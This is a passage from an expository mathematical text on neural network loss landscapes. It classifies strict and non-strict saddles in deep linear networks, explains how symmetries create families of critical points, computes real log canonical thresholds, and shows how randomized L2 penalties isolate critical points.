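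For the three-weight loss, Σ_XY = 1, and r = 0 on the axes. The blocks are single numbers, so each has rank 0 only if it is zero.

| Pivot | Inner block | Outer block | Tightened if |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | w_3 | w_3 = 0 |
| (3, 1) | w_2 | 1 | w_2 = 0 |
| (3, 2) | 1 | w_1 | w_1 = 0 |

At (a, 0, 0) with a ≠ 0, the pivot (3, 2) is not tightened, and w_3 and w_2 are the weights we changed to lower the loss. The same holds on the other two axes, where the pivot that is not tightened is again the pair of zero weights. At the origin, all three pivots are tightened.

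### The classification

The theorem covers the square loss without weight decay; adding weight decay would change the classification. It makes the same assumptions about the data as Kawaguchi's theorem: Σ_XX and Σ_XY have full rank, there are no more outputs than inputs, and the eigenvalues of Σ are distinct. The hidden layers can have any widths. The assumptions make all the eigenvalues of Σ positive, so a higher rank always allows a lower loss. This can fail without full rank: if the inputs and targets are uncorrelated (Σ_XY = 0), setting all the weights to zero is already optimal.

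Call S *leading* if it contains the eigenvectors with the r largest eigenvalues. For r = 0, the empty set counts as leading. Every critical point then falls into one of these cases:

| Rank r of W | Is S leading? | Is the point tightened? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal to the bottleneck width | yes | irrelevant | global minimum |
| equal to the bottleneck width | no | irrelevant | strict saddle |
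| below the bottleneck width | no | irrelevant | strict saddle |
| below the bottleneck width | yes | no | strict saddle |
| below the bottleneck width | yes | yes | non-strict saddle |

In the three-weight example, the bottleneck width is 1. The surface has r = 1 and belongs in the first row, while the axes have r = 0 and belong in the last two rows.

Very few choices of S allow non-strict saddles. With 20 outputs and a bottleneck width of 10, there are 616,666 possible sets. One gives the global minima, the ten leading sets with 0 to 9 eigenvectors allow non-strict saddles, and the other 616,655 give only strict saddles. Wendin and Altafini (2025) point out in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that a bottleneck does not itself create non-strict saddles, because a critical point that uses the full bottleneck rank is either a global minimum or a strict saddle.

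### Why each case holds

If S is not leading, we can use the rotation from the earlier proofs, which turns an eigenvector in S towards an omitted one with a larger eigenvalue. A small rotation lowers the loss in proportion to the square of its angle, so the saddle is strict. The middle layers don't affect this result because the path through them that carries the rotating eigenvector is already nonzero.

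If S is leading, this rotation no longer helps, since W is already the best matrix of its rank, so lowering the loss requires raising the rank. When some pivot (i, j) is not tightened, Achour and colleagues choose changes V_j and βV_i that let a missing eigenvector enter W. The coefficient of t² is then aβ² + cβ, with a ≥ 0 and c ≠ 0. The aβ² term comes from changing layer i alone, and the cβ term from changing both layers. As β shrinks, aβ² shrinks faster than cβ, so a small β with the opposite sign to c makes the coefficient negative.

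The tightened case is harder because the proof must rule out every combination of changes to every layer. In the coordinates that separate the idle parts, the ‖DX‖² part of the coefficient contains ‖A_3‖² + ‖A_4‖² for two matrices A_3 and A_4, and the sum over pairs equals −2⟨A_3, A_4⟩. These add up to ‖A_3 − A_4‖², and the remaining terms are also nonnegative. The shorter proof by Wendin and Altafini, which covers the case where three of the idle parts are zero, shows why S has to be leading. One of the remaining terms is a sum of squares, each multiplied by the difference between a kept and an omitted eigenvalue, and these differences are all positive only if S is leading.

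Earlier work had tested only the pivot (H, 1). Its outer block is Σ_XY, so only the rank of the middle product W_{H−1}···W_2 matters. Kawaguchi's condition for a strict saddle was that this rank equals the smallest hidden width. *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (Chitour, Liao and Couillet, 2018) showed that it is enough for the rank to exceed r. In the three-weight example, this test detects the strict saddle (0, a, 0), where the middle weight is nonzero, but misses (a, 0, 0), which can be detected by checking every pivot.

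### Two layers and three layers

A two-layer network has a single pivot, (2, 1), whose inner block is the identity and whose outer block is Σ_XY. Both blocks have rank at least equal to the bottleneck width, so the pivot is never tightened when r is below that width. All saddles of a two-layer network are therefore strict. When both layers change, there is no third layer that could block the new path.

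With three or more layers, every rank below the bottleneck width has both strict and non-strict saddles with a leading S. Take the earlier 2×2 example, where M = [2 1; 1 2], and use three layers of width 2. The following weights keep u_1 and leave out u_2:

- W_3 has columns u_1 and 0;
- W_2 = [1 0; 0 z];
- W_1 has rows 3u_1ᵀ and 0.

The end-to-end matrix is 3u_1u_1ᵀ and the loss is 1, whatever the value of z. Replacing the zero column of W_3 with tu_2 and the zero row of W_1 with tu_2ᵀ changes the loss to (1 − zt²)². If z is positive, the loss falls at second order, and if z is negative, reversing the sign of one of the two changes has the same effect. If z = 0, these changes alone leave the loss at 1. Setting z to t as well gives the loss (1 − t³)², which falls only at third order. The saddle is therefore strict for z ≠ 0 and non-strict for z = 0, although z does not affect the function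 the network computes.

When z = 0, all three layers have rank 1, the same as W. Achour and colleagues note that three layers of rank r are always enough to make a critical point tightened. They aren't necessary, though. In a four-layer version of the example, let W_2 and W_3 be zero, let W_4 have columns u_1 and 0, and let W_1 have rows u_2ᵀ and 0. Only W_2 and W_3 have rank 0, the same as W. Changing them can add only a multiple of u_1u_2ᵀ to W, which doesn't reduce the loss because M = 3u_1u_1ᵀ + u_2u_2ᵀ has no component in that direction. The outer block W_1Σ_XYW_4 is zero even though neither W_1 nor W_4 is zero, and the saddle is non-strict.

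### A formula for every global minimum

The coordinates used in the proof also give an explicit formula for the global minima. Let S be the leading set whose size equals the bottleneck width. Put its eigenvectors in the columns of U_S and the other eigenvectors in the columns of U_Q. The weights are a global minimum exactly when

W_H = [U_S, U_Q Z_H] D_{H−1}⁻¹,

W_i = D_i [I 0; 0 Z_i] D_{i−1}⁻¹ for 1 < i < H,

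W_1 = D_1 [U_SᵀM; Z_1],

for some invertible matrices D_i and some matrices Z_i.

The D_i and Z_i can be chosen freely. The D_i change the coordinates in the hidden layers, and each one cancels in the end-to-end product W. The Z_i also have no effect on W, because the narrowest layer has no idle directions, so no signal can pass from input to output through the idle parts alone. For the three-weight loss, the formula reduces to w_1 = d_1, w_2 = d_2/d_1 and w_3 = 1/d_2 with nonzero d_1 and d_2, which covers the entire surface w_1w_2w_3 = 1. By contrast, Zhou and Liang's recursive description leaves equations to solve.

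Critical points of lower rank have the same form with a smaller S, but their Z_i can no longer be chosen freely. Setting any two of them to zero is sufficient, but other choices work. In the 2×2 example with three layers, let W_3 have columns u_1 and 0, let W_2 = [0 0; 0 1], and let W_1 have rows u_2ᵀ and 0. Then W = 0 and all the gradients are zero, although no layer is zero. The theorem can classify any given critical point but does not list all critical points, because a complete formula would have to include every such cancellation.

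### Saddles and learning one rank at a time

At every non-strict saddle, W minimizes ‖RX − Y‖² over all matrices R of rank at most r. The converse is false, as the example with z ≠ 0 shows.

This matters for training because networks that start from small weights often learn the singular values of the data one at a time, from largest to smallest, with a plateau before each new one. On a plateau, W is close to a best approximation of some rank r. With three or more layers, such a W can belong to either kind of saddle, so we cannot tell which kind is nearby from the loss, or even from W. Achour and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had studied which kind training approaches. They expected non-strict saddles to be much rarer but to delay training for longer, as these saddles did in the runs with Adam.

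Wendin and Altafini argue that training from small weights passes near non-strict saddles. Under gradient flow, the matrix W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} − W_iW_iᵀ stays constant for every i, which generalizes the conservation of v² − w² in the two-weight example. If all the weights start small, these matrices stay small while some of the weights grow, so neighbouring layers end up with nearly the same singular values. At a critical point where the matrices are exactly zero, every layer has the same rank as W and all the idle parts are zero. With three or more layers, such a point is tightened. The rank of W can then rise only if all H layers change, so moving a distance t from the point along any straight line in the weights can lower the loss by at most order t^H. This would explain why plateaus become flatter with depth.

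The argument is not a proof that training always learns in this order, and Wendin and Altafini give an exception. Suppose the data matrix is diagonal, all layers are diagonal, and they share the same nonnegative diagonal entries. An entry z that has to learn the singular value σ then follows

dz/dt = z^{H−1}(σ − z^H).

With three layers, an entry with σ = 3 that starts at 0.01 takes about 33 units of time to grow, while one with σ = 1 that starts at 0.04 takes about 25. The network therefore learns the smaller singular value first and passes near a saddle whose S is not leading. That saddle is strict, but its direction of negative curvature rotates one eigenvector towards another, and diagonal weights never move in that direction. The set of diagonal starting points has zero volume, so a random start would avoid it.

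Non-strict saddles are also an obstacle to proving that training succeeds. Chitour and colleagues conjecture that, for almost all data, gradient flow on a deep linear network reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. They prove this for one hidden layer, where all saddles are strict. A proof for deeper networks would require knowing which starting points lead to the saddles without negative curvature, and second derivatives are not enough to determine this. The higher-order conditions of Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg do determine it for some of these saddles.

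Achour and colleagues re-examine an earlier proof that gradient descent from a standard random start reaches a global minimum with high probability if the hidden layers are wide enough. The proof shows that W_H···W_2 keeps full rank at every step, and they conclude that gradient descent never lands on a non-strict saddle. The same condition also excludes strict saddles. At a critical point (W_H···W_2)ᵀG = 0, and when W_H···W_2 has as many independent rows as there are outputs, this forces G = 0, so the point is a global minimum.

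## Symmetry and dimension arguments: why critical points are rarely isolated

The invertible matrices D_i in the formula for a deep linear network's global minima cancel in the end-to-end matrix. The same cancellation works at every critical point, including saddles, so almost none of them are isolated. ReLU networks have less symmetry, but enough that their critical points also form families.

Both arguments use an invertible linear map T of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged, so that L(Tθ) = L(θ) for every θ. The slope of the loss at Tθ in the direction Tv then equals the slope at θ in the direction v. So T takes critical points to critical points and, where the loss has kinks, stationary points to stationary points. If T can vary continuously from the identity, and this moves a critical point θ, then θ lies on a curve of critical points and is not isolated.

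### Inserting a matrix and its inverse

The layer-basis symmetry of a deep linear network replaces each W_i with P_i W_i P_{i−1}⁻¹, where P_i is any invertible matrix for each hidden layer i, and P_0 and P_H are identity matrices. Like the D_i, the P_i cancel, so the end-to-end matrix does not change.

In a network with at least two layers, the only critical point that can be isolated is the one where all weights are zero. At any other critical point, some layer is nonzero. Multiplying that layer by cI and a neighbouring layer by (1/c)I, where I is the identity matrix, gives a different critical point nearby when c is close but not equal to 1.

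The all-zero point is always critical when H ≥ 2, because the gradient with respect to each layer contains the other layers as factors. With three or more layers, it is never isolated. If one layer takes arbitrary values and the others stay at zero, the gradient with respect to any layer contains a zero factor, so all these points are critical, and some are arbitrarily close to the origin.

With two layers, the conditions for a critical point are W_2ᵀG = 0 and GW_1ᵀ = 0, where G = 2(W_2W_1Σ_XX − Σ_YX). Near the origin, G is close to −2Σ_YX, so if Σ_YX is square and invertible, G is also invertible there. The two conditions then imply W_2 = 0 and W_1 = 0, so the origin is an isolated critical point.

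If Σ_YX is not invertible, as is always the case when it is not square, a line of critical points passes through the origin. Some nonzero vector v satisfies Σ_YX v = 0, or some nonzero vector u satisfies uᵀΣ_YX = 0. In the first case, set W_2 = 0 and let W_1 have first row tvᵀ and zeros elsewhere. Then G = −2Σ_YX and GW_1ᵀ = 0, so the point is critical for every t. In the second case, the same argument works with W_1 = 0 and with W_2 having first column tu and zeros elsewhere.

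The unpenalized square loss of a deep linear network therefore has an isolated critical point exactly when H = 2, the input and output dimensions are equal, and Σ_YX is invertible. This holds for any hidden width, and the isolated point is the origin.

| Network and data | Is the origin isolated? | Critical points close to it |
|---|---|---|
| two layers, targets equal to the inputs, inputs spanning the input space | yes | none |
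| two layers, inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), targets (2, 1) and (1, 2) | yes | none |
| two layers, the same inputs, both targets (1, 1) | no | W_2 = 0, first row of W_1 equal to t(1, −1) |
| two layers, more inputs than outputs | no | W_2 = 0, first row of W_1 equal to tvᵀ with Σ_YX v = 0 |
| three or more layers, any data | no | one nonzero layer |

If the origin is an isolated critical point, it is also nondegenerate. Up to second order, the loss near it is tr(Σ_YY) − 2tr(W_2W_1Σ_XY). The Hessian eigenvalues are 2σ and −2σ for each singular value σ of Σ_YX, and each appears once per hidden neuron. In the second row of the table, the singular values are 3 and 1, so the eigenvalues are ±6 and ±2. All other critical points lie on curves of critical points and so have singular Hessians. A critical point of this loss is therefore isolated exactly when it is nondegenerate, unlike the minimum of x⁴,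 which is isolated but degenerate.

### Rescaling ReLU neurons

A ReLU between two layers rules out most changes of basis but allows positive rescaling. Since max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for c > 0, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights w_i by c and divide its outgoing weight a_i by c without changing the function. This changes the weights of every neuron with a nonzero weight, so in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no output bias, the all-zero point is again the only stationary point that could be isolated.

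With two or more inputs, even this point is not isolated. Let (x_k, y_k) be the training examples and define

g(w) = Σ_k y_k max(0, w·x_k).

When only one neuron is nonzero, with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, the loss is the sum of the squared targets, minus 2a·g(w), plus a term proportional to a². If g(w) = 0 for some nonzero w, then the point where the neuron has incoming weights tw and outgoing weight 0 is stationary for every t > 0, because no small change to the weights has a first-order effect on the loss.

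If g has no such zero, it has the same sign for every nonzero w, because with two or more inputs we can move continuously between any two nonzero vectors without passing through zero. If g is positive, we set the incoming weights to zero and the outgoing weight to −t. Moving the incoming weights in any direction ω changes the loss at the rate 2t·g(ω), which is positive, so the point is stationary. If g is negative, the same argument works with an outgoing weight of +t.

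The origin can be isolated when the network has a single input and no hidden bias. For example, if the inputs 1 and −1 have targets 1 and −1, then g(1) = 1 and g(−1) = −1, and the origin is isolated. A hidden bias removes this exception because it acts as a second input fixed at 1. Adding an output bias does not make isolated points possible either. Rescaling rules out isolation except where all weights other than the output bias are zero, and there the argument used at the origin applies with the targets minus their mean.

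### Neurons that are off and neurons in duplicate

Rescaling gives one flat direction per neuron, but a neuron that is off on all the training data has more. If w_i·x_k is negative for every k, small changes to w_i and a_i leave the network's outputs on the data unchanged, so every direction in the neuron's weights is flat. If the neuron has a bias, making it sufficiently negative always produces this state. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the example max(0, −x_1 − x_2 − 1) with nonnegative inputs, and deletes such neurons before analysing the network.

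Duplicate neurons are another source of flat directions, whatever the activation function. Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000 that every critical point of a network with k hidden neurons gives a line of critical points in a network with k + 1. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem. Suppose a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights a is split into two neurons that both have incoming weights w, with outgoing weights γa and (1 − γ)a. The network then computes the same function for every γ. Each of these points is critical because the loss derivatives with respect to the new outgoing weights equal the old ones, which were zero, and those with respect to the incoming weights are γ and 1 − γ times the old ones, which were also zero.

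Conversely, Ding, Li and Sun (2026) prove in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* that, for smooth activations, the split point is critical only if the original point was. Splitting one neuron into q copies gives a flat set of dimension q − 1. Şimşek and colleagues showed in 2021 that the number of these sets grows factorially with width, since there are many ways to choose and order the duplicates.

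At a kink of a ReLU loss, the original point may have positive one-sided slopes, and a negative γ would turn some of them negative. The argument therefore guarantees stationarity only for γ between 0 and 1.

Splitting can change a minimum into a saddle. To see when, move the incoming weights of the two copies by (1 − γ)δ and −γδ. The first-order effects on the network's output cancel. For a smooth activation σ, the second-order change in the loss is

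γ(1 − γ) δᵀBδ, where B = a Σ_k (f(x_k) − y_k) σ″(w·x_k) x_k x_kᵀ.

Ding and colleagues call a matrix of this kind the inner Hessian. Suppose the original point is a nondegenerate local minimum. If B is positive definite, the points with γ between 0 and 1 are local minima and those outside this interval are saddles. If B is negative definite, the minima are outside the interval. If B has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle. Splitting a saddle gives saddles whatever B is.

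For a ReLU network on a finite data set, σ″ is zero away from the kinks, so B gives no information. But as long as the two copies are active on the same examples, their joint contribution is (a_1w_1 + a_2w_2)·x, which a single neuron with weights close to the original ones could also produce. Suppose the original point is a local minimum, a is nonzero, and w is not orthogonal to any training input. Then every point on the line is also a local minimum, so adding a neuron by duplication does not make it possible to escape a bad minimum.

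Martinelli and colleagues trained networks of one to five hidden neurons, without biases, on a regression task with two inputs. Depending on the width, between 10% and 30% of random starts converged to a point with duplicated neurons, meaning that at least two had the same incoming weights. Adding biases removed almost all the stable segments, so this rate is probably a poor guide to larger networks with biases.

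### Isolation depends on the coordinates

Whether a critical point is isolated depends on which numbers we count as parameters. The two-weight loss ½(1 − vw)² has a continuum of minima along vw = 1 and a saddle at the origin. If we fix v at 1, the loss becomes ½(1 − w)², whose only critical point is a nondegenerate minimum at w = 1.

The same step works for ReLU networks when the outgoing weights are positive, because a·max(0, w·x) = max(0, aw·x) for a > 0. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, fix all outgoing weights at 1 for this reason. They study a student with k neurons learning from a teacher with d orthogonal neurons on Gaussian inputs, and find spurious local minima whose Hessians have no zero eigenvalues, so these minima are isolated when the outgoing weights are fixed. If the outgoing weights could vary, each minimum would belong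 to a k-dimensional family, with one scale factor per neuron.

Fixing the outgoing weights does not remove the flat directions that come from splitting a neuron. When the student has more neurons than the teacher (k > d), the global minima in Arjevani and Field's model form a connected set of dimension k − d. With one extra neuron, two student neurons can have incoming weights γv and (1 − γ)v, and their outputs sum to that of a teacher neuron with weights v for any γ between 0 and 1.

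A network with all outgoing weights fixed at 1 cannot represent a neuron with a negative outgoing weight. *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction by describing each neuron by a mass s = a‖w‖ and a direction w/‖w‖, neither of which changes under rescaling. In d dimensions, each neuron then has d independent parameters instead of d + 1.

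They prove that weights with every w_i nonzero are a critical point exactly when their masses and directions are, and that the same holds for local minima and spurious local minima. It does not hold for isolation, because a minimum can be strict in mass-and-direction coordinates but lie on a continuum in the raw weights. Even in mass-and-direction coordinates, two neurons with the same direction can exchange mass as long as s_1 + s_2 stays constant.

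### The dimension of the families

For deep linear networks, we can calculate exactly how large these families are. The fibre of a matrix W is the set of all weights whose end-to-end matrix is W. If the network can express the least-squares solution M, the fibre of M is the set of global minima. For other matrices, the fibre may contain only a few critical points.

Suppose all H layers are n×n and W is invertible. The first H − 1 layers can be any invertible matrices, and the last layer must then be W(W_{H−1}···W_1)⁻¹. The fibre therefore has dimension (H − 1)n² in a space of dimension Hn², so its codimension is n². With three 10×10 layers, for example, the fibre has dimension 200 in a 300-dimensional space.

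This fibre is smooth, with no crossings or corners. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, note that the same is true for layers of any widths whenever the rank of W equals the bottleneck width. If M is invertible, the Hessian at each global minimum has n² positive eigenvalues and (H − 1)n² zero eigenvalues. The zero eigenvalues correspond to directions along the fibre, so the loss is Morse–Bott there.

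At lower ranks, smooth pieces of the fibre can cross. The simplest case is vw = 0, whose solutions are the two coordinate axes. If the target is 0 instead of 1, the two-weight loss is ½(vw)² and every point on the axes is a global minimum. At (v, 0) with v ≠ 0, the Hessian eigenvalues are v² and 0. At the origin both eigenvalues are zero, but the minima form only two crossing lines, so the Morse–Bott property fails there.

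For two 2×2 layers with W_2W_1 = 0, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list three pieces:

- W_1 = 0, with codimension 4;
- W_2 = 0, with codimension 4;
- both layers have rank at most 1 and W_2W_1 = 0, with codimension 3.

The third piece is the largest. A rank-one W_1 has three degrees of freedom, and a W_2 that sends the column space of W_1 to zero has two more, so the fibre of the zero matrix has dimension five in the eight-dimensional weight space. The fibre of an invertible matrix has only dimension four.

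When M is invertible, almost no points in this five-dimensional set are critical. In the example with targets (2, 1) and (1, 2), only the origin is critical. If the inputs and targets are uncorrelated, M = 0 and every point in the set is a global minimum.

Depth increases the difference in fibre dimension between matrices of different rank. For H layers of size n×n with H > n, the fibre of the zero matrix has codimension n(n + 1)/2, independent of H, while the fibre of an invertible matrix has codimension n², nearly twice as large when n is large.

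Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also found, to their surprise, that the codimension does not depend on the order of the layer widths. A two-layer network with widths 2, 2, 3 has 10 weights, and one with widths 2, 3, 2 has 12. The fibre of zero has three pieces in the first network and two in the second, but the largest pieces have codimension 4 in both.

### The real log canonical threshold

Codimension counts the directions in which the loss rises but doesn't measure how fast it rises. The zero sets of x² and x⁴ both have codimension 1, yet x⁴ is much flatter near zero. The real log canonical threshold depends on both the number of directions and the rate of increase.

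Let K(θ) be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. The threshold λ is the supremum of the numbers s for which K^(−s) has a finite integral near every minimum. Flat minima make K^(−s) large over a wide area, so they lower λ. An equivalent description, which Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, use near a single minimum, is that the volume of the weights with K ≤ ε shrinks like

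ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε goes to zero. The whole number m is called the multiplicity.

| K | Codimension of the minima | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x² + y² | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| (1 − vw)² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (vw)² | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

The last row can be checked directly. In the square where v and w lie between 0 and 1, the area with vw ≤ δ is δ + δ log(1/δ). Setting δ = √ε gives λ = 1/2, and the logarithm gives m = 2. The crossing at the origin therefore changes only the multiplicity m.

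In Bayesian learning, λ measures the effective number of parameters. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior distribution over the weights and reweights it by how well each setting explains the data. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over the prior, gives to the n observations. A low free energy means that the model as a whole explains the data well. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states its expansion as

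F_n = n L_n(θ_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term,

where L_n(θ_0) is the average loss of the best weights on the data. The reason for the λ log n term is that after n observations, only weights with K below roughly 1/n still explain the data about as well as the best ones. Their prior probability is about n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and taking minus the logarithm gives the two middle terms.

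For a nondegenerate minimum with p parameters, λ = p/2, so the second term is the usual penalty of ½ log n per parameter. Degenerate minima have a smaller λ, so their penalty is smaller. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) adds that λ determines how the error on new data behaves as n grows. Here K is the expected loss over the true data distribution, rather than the loss on a fixed training set.

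### Half the codimension

For any analytic loss, λ is at most half the codimension of the set of minima. Near a smooth point of that set, K is at most a constant times the squared distance to the set. The region where K ≤ ε therefore contains a tube with radius proportional to √ε, whose volume shrinks in proportion to √ε raised to the codimension. λ can be strictly smaller than this bound, as it is for x⁴.

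Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi showed that deep linear networks reach the upper limit, so λ is exactly half the codimension of the fibre of the true matrix. The result applies to a linear network that learns a linear map it can express, from data with Gaussian noise. They computed the codimension by treating the layers as a chain of linear maps and classifying all such chains by the ranks of their partial products. Half this codimension matches a formula for λ that Aoyagi had found by a different method. They call these networks "mildly singular" because the crossings do not lower λ below what the dimension alone implies.

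Aoyagi's formula works for any widths. Let r be the rank of the true matrix. Subtract r from every layer width, including the input and output, and sort the results in increasing order. Let ℓ be the largest number for which the first ℓ + 1 of them add up to at least ℓ times the last of those ℓ + 1. Call their sum A and the sum of their squares Q, and let e = A − (⌈A/ℓ⌉ − 1)ℓ, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. Then

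λ = ½ r(d_in + d_out − r) + e(ℓ − e)/(4ℓ) + A²/(4ℓ) − Q/4,

m = e(ℓ − e) + 1,

where d_in and d_out are the input and output dimensions.

For two 2×2 layers and the zero matrix, the reduced widths are 2, 2, 2, so ℓ = 2, A = 6, Q = 12 and e = 2. This gives λ = 3/2, half the codimension of 3 found above. For two layers of width one, the formula gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as in the last row of the table. If every layer has a bias, λ increases by only half the number of outputs, because together the biases only shift the output.

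The next table gives λ for networks whose layers are all 10×10.

| Rank of the true matrix | 1 layer (100 weights) | 2 layers (200 weights) | 10 layers (1,000 weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| 5 | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

All three networks express the same functions. Extra layers never raise λ, and they lower it when the true matrix has low rank. In the Bayesian setting, a deeper linear network therefore incurs a smaller penalty for learning a low-rank map, even though it has ten times as many weights. This result describes the volume of low-loss weights, which need not determine where gradient descent ends up.

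The theorem concerns the smallest threshold over the whole fibre. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expected the same equality to hold near each minimum but did not prove it. The theorem also does not cover saddles.

Exact values of λ are rare because the general method requires a resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates that is usually intractable for large models. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore used deep linear networks to test algorithms that estimate λ by sampling weights near a minimum. They compared five algorithms on networks with up to about 100 million parameters and found that the best ones recover useful local information, though no existing theory guarantees that they converge for these losses.

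### Flat families in deep nonlinear networks

Most smooth activations allow neither changes of basis nor rescaling, but deep networks that use them still have large families of critical points. *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) studies fully connected networks with biases, the square loss and a smooth increasing activation with σ(0) = 0, such as tanh. Its results on the following two families hold for any width.

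Cooper's star locus consists of weights that satisfy these conditions:

- the last matrix W_H is zero, and so is some earlier matrix W_k;
- the hidden biases from layer k onwards are zero;
- the output bias is the mean of the targets.

The network then outputs the mean target for every input. Changing any earlier layer has no effect, because W_H is zero. Changing W_H alone has no effect either, because W_k and the zero biases make the last hidden layer output zero. The output bias is already optimal, so the point is critical. The remaining weights are free, which gives the star locus positive dimension whenever H ≥ 3. If all hidden layers have width m and W_1 is the earlier matrix set to zero, the H − 2 matrices between W_1 and W_H are free, so the dimension is at least (H − 2)m². (Cooper's simplified formula for equal widths gives a smaller number in wide networks because it leaves out this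 case.)

The core locus is the part of the star locus where at least two earlier matrices are zero and the hidden biases are zero from the first of them onwards. It has positive dimension when H ≥ 4. Changing only two layers cannot make the output depend on the input, because at least three matrices are zero. Changing a hidden bias and W_H together can shift the output, but only by the same amount for every example, and this has no second-order effect on the loss because the mean is already optimal. With n training examples, the Hessian therefore has the eigenvalue 2n once per output, from the output bias, and all its other eigenvalues are zero.

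These points resemble the origin of the three-weight loss ½(1 − w_1w_2w_3)², where the loss decreases only at third order. Cooper left open whether gradient flow can reach the core locus from a set of starting points with positive volume, as it can reach the saddle of x³. The Hessian result does not carry over to ReLU networks because ReLU is not smooth at zero. The first-order argument still applies, so the points of the star locus are stationary for ReLU networks too.

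Cooper also describes the global minima of networks with p parameters and b outputs, where p exceeds the number n of training examples. After an arbitrarily small change to the data, if any weights fit every example exactly, they form a smooth manifold of dimension p − bn. With 10,000 parameters, one output and 1,000 examples, the manifold has 9,000 dimensions. This count subtracts one dimension for each equation that the weights must satisfy and doesn't use symmetry.

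If every hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples, the loss has flat directions in the last layer's weights at every critical point. The outputs of the last hidden layer on the n examples span at most n dimensions, so W_H can change in the other directions without changing the network's outputs on those examples. The Hessian therefore has at least (m + 1 − n)b zero eigenvalues, where m is the width of the last hidden layer. Building on earlier work that ruled out strict local minima in such networks, Cooper shows that any isolated local minimum must be global. Cooper left open whether these networks can have isolated saddles.

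## Perturbation arguments and computer algebra: penalties that isolate critical points

A penalty on the weights can break the families of critical points that symmetry creates into isolated points. The generalized L2 penalty,

½(c_1θ_1² + ... + c_pθ_p²),

gives each of the p weights its own coefficient, and weight decay is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal. For almost all choices of unequal coefficients, this penalty isolates every critical point of any smooth network. Weight decay fails to do so even in a linear network with two hidden neurons.

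### From a hyperbola to two points

Add a penalty with positive coefficients a and b to the two-weight loss:

f(v, w) = ½(1 − vw)² + ½(av² + bw²).

With s = 1 − vw for the error, the gradient is zero when av = sw and bw = sv. The origin is one solution, and at any other solution both weights are nonzero. Multiplying the two equations then gives s² = ab. The first equation also gives av² = s·vw, so s and vw must have the same sign. This rules out a negative s, because vw = 1 − s would then be positive. So s = √(ab) and vw = 1 − √(ab), which is positive only if ab < 1. In that case there are exactly two solutions besides the origin, (v, w) and (−v, −w), with

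v² = √(b/a)(1 − √(ab)) and w² = √(a/b)(1 − √(ab)).

The Hessian at both points has determinant 4√(ab)(1 − √(ab)) and positive diagonal entries, so they are nondegenerate minima. The origin is still a strict saddle, since the Hessian there has negative determinant ab − 1.

For a = 0.01 and b = 0.04, the minima are (1.4, 0.7) and (−1.4, −0.7). The Hessian eigenvalues there are about 2.47 and 0.03, so the loss is still almost flat along the old valley.

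The original loss is constant along the hyperbola vw = 1, so only the penalty varies there. The penalty is lowest where av² = bw². If a and b shrink towards zero in a fixed ratio, the two minima approach these points. A different ratio gives different points on the hyperbola.

If ab > 1, the penalty is so strong that the origin is the only critical point, and it is a nondegenerate minimum. If ab = 1, the origin is still an isolated minimum, but its Hessian is singular. The penalized loss is therefore Morse for all positive a and b except those on the curve ab = 1, which has zero area.

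### Why almost any coefficients work

Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface Of Deep Linear Networks*, proved that for linear networks of any depth with the square loss, almost all choices of penalty coefficients make every critical point with no zero weight isolated and nondegenerate. The exceptions have zero volume, so coefficients drawn at random work with probability one. The coefficients can be as small as we like. Mehta and colleagues suggest using ordinary weight decay and adding a small random amount to each coefficient, drawn once and then kept fixed.

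The proof relies on Sard's theorem. If we add a linear function c·θ to a smooth function f, the critical points of the sum are the points where ∇f = −c, and its Hessian is the matrix of derivatives of ∇f. Sard's theorem implies that for almost every c, this matrix is invertible at all of these points, so the sum is Morse. Where no weight is zero, we can use the squares θ_i² as coordinates, and the generalized L2 penalty is linear in them.

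This argument fails where a weight is zero, because θ_i² has zero slope there and changing its coefficient does not tilt the function. Lerario (2011), in *Plenty of Morse functions by perturbing with sums of squares*, solved this problem for all smooth functions. He groups the points by which of their coordinates are zero and treats each group in two steps:

1. Choose the coefficients of the nonzero coordinates so that the function restricted to these coordinates is Morse. It then has at most countably many critical points.
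2. At each of these points, the determinant of the full Hessian is a polynomial in the remaining coefficients. Its highest-order term is their product times a nonzero number, so the determinant is zero only for exceptional coefficients.

At the origin of the two-weight loss, both weights are zero and the polynomial is ab − 1.

Mehta and colleagues also prove a theorem for critical points with a given pattern of zero weights, but their proof varies only the nonzero weights. This is enough to show that all critical points are isolated, since there are finitely many patterns and each contains finitely many critical points. Showing that the full Hessian is nonsingular also requires Lerario's second step.

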